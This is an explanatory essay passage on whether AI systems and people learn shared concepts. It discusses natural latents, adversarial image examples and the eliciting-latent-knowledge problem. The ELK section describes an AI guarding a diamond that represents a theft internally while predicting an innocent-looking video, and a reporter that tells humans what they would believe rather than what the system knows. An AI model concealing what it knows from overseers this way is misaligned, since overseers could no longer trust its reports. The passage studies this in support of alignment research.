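The mass of the Sun roughly has the two properties that define what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent. Anyone can calculate it from the distance and period of a single planet, and it explains why all the planets' distances and periods follow Kepler's third law. But their theorem applies only to reasoners who account for what the planets have in common. A network that predicts each planet's path only from that planet's past may never need to do so. This could be one reason predicting orbits accurately did not require a law of gravity.

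The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. In some situations, no natural latent exists. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it or compute it in a reasonable time.

It also leaves open which concepts a mind will learn. In 2023 Chan and colleagues complained that no theorem yet showed that different minds learn similar concepts, or that these concepts are clearly separate from one another. For example, a system might track a gear's speed and temperature separately, or only some mixture of the two. Chan and colleagues also wanted many more experiments. Progress may be slow partly because the field is tiny. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that it has one to ten full-time researchers.

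*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often converge but attributes less of that convergence to the world. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast. But both also inherited a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same sea with very different bodies. Agreement among similar learners could likewise depend on something they share. The same doubt applies to the Platonic representation hypothesis.

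The essay's best evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but adding a pattern that people can barely see can make it label an apple a toaster. Researchers led by Fort trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people. For instance, a cloud image altered to be classified as a mountain had a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The human-like concept therefore depended on how people had designed the classifier as well as on the photographs.

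A commenter on the essay replied that some pressures are nearly universal, especially the need to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. The main dispute is whether those pressures are enough to produce shared concepts.

### Finding out what a machine knows

This dispute matters for AI safety because people may need to know what a system has inferred, as well as what it predicts. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The center's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the system could represent the theft internally and still correctly predict an ordinary-looking video.

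One could train a program, called a reporter, to answer questions about whether the diamond is still there, using correct answers that people supply in cases they understand. But two different reporters could pass this training. One would translate the system's information about the diamond into human terms, while the other would predict what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when the video misled people, and in those cases people could not supply the correct answer. This is another example of underdetermination, so the result of training would depend on the reporter's inductive bias.

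If the guarding system has a concept close to "diamond", translation may be easy, and a bias towards simple solutions could favour the honest reporter. But if the system divides the world very differently, imitating a person may be easier than translating. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network is a harmless example of this difficulty, since it predicted positions well but gave poor answers about forces.

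Chan and colleagues think shared concepts would make research on the inner workings of AI systems more likely to succeed. Without them, researchers might have to put more effort into making systems use human concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the possibility that human and AI concepts match in ordinary situations but differ under strong pressure, as with the apple and the toaster. A system's concept of good behaviour could then pass many tests and still fail when the system pursued it very hard.

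### Predictions, formulations, ontology and questions

Machines will probably agree with people most closely about predictions, wherever both can make the same measurements. For example, watching the sky will reveal a wrong eclipse forecast whether a person or a machine made it. Disagreements should last longest where tests are rare, as they did among scientists studying the early universe.

Formulations are likely to differ more. Models that learned from human books will start with ours, but they have less need for a theory that someone can hold in their head. They would probably use huge tables and very long derivations alongside short laws. People may be able to shorten some of these, as Sernau and colleagues did with the Riemann proof, though they needed Claude's help.

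Machines and people will probably share concepts for things that leave traces in many places, such as planets and temperatures. They are much less likely to agree about things that nobody can check independently, such as the particle paths in Bohm's theory, since physicists already disagree about those. Systems that learn mainly from their own instruments may also develop useful concepts that people lack.

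The choice of questions could vary most. Chinese and Greek astronomers saw the same sky with similar eyes but wanted to know different things about it. People now set most of the problems that AI systems work on, and human writing shapes how the systems approach them, so existing results reveal little about what machines would choose to study. If machines start to choose for themselves, people could find it hard to notice which questions have been left out, because an unasked question produces no failed predictions.
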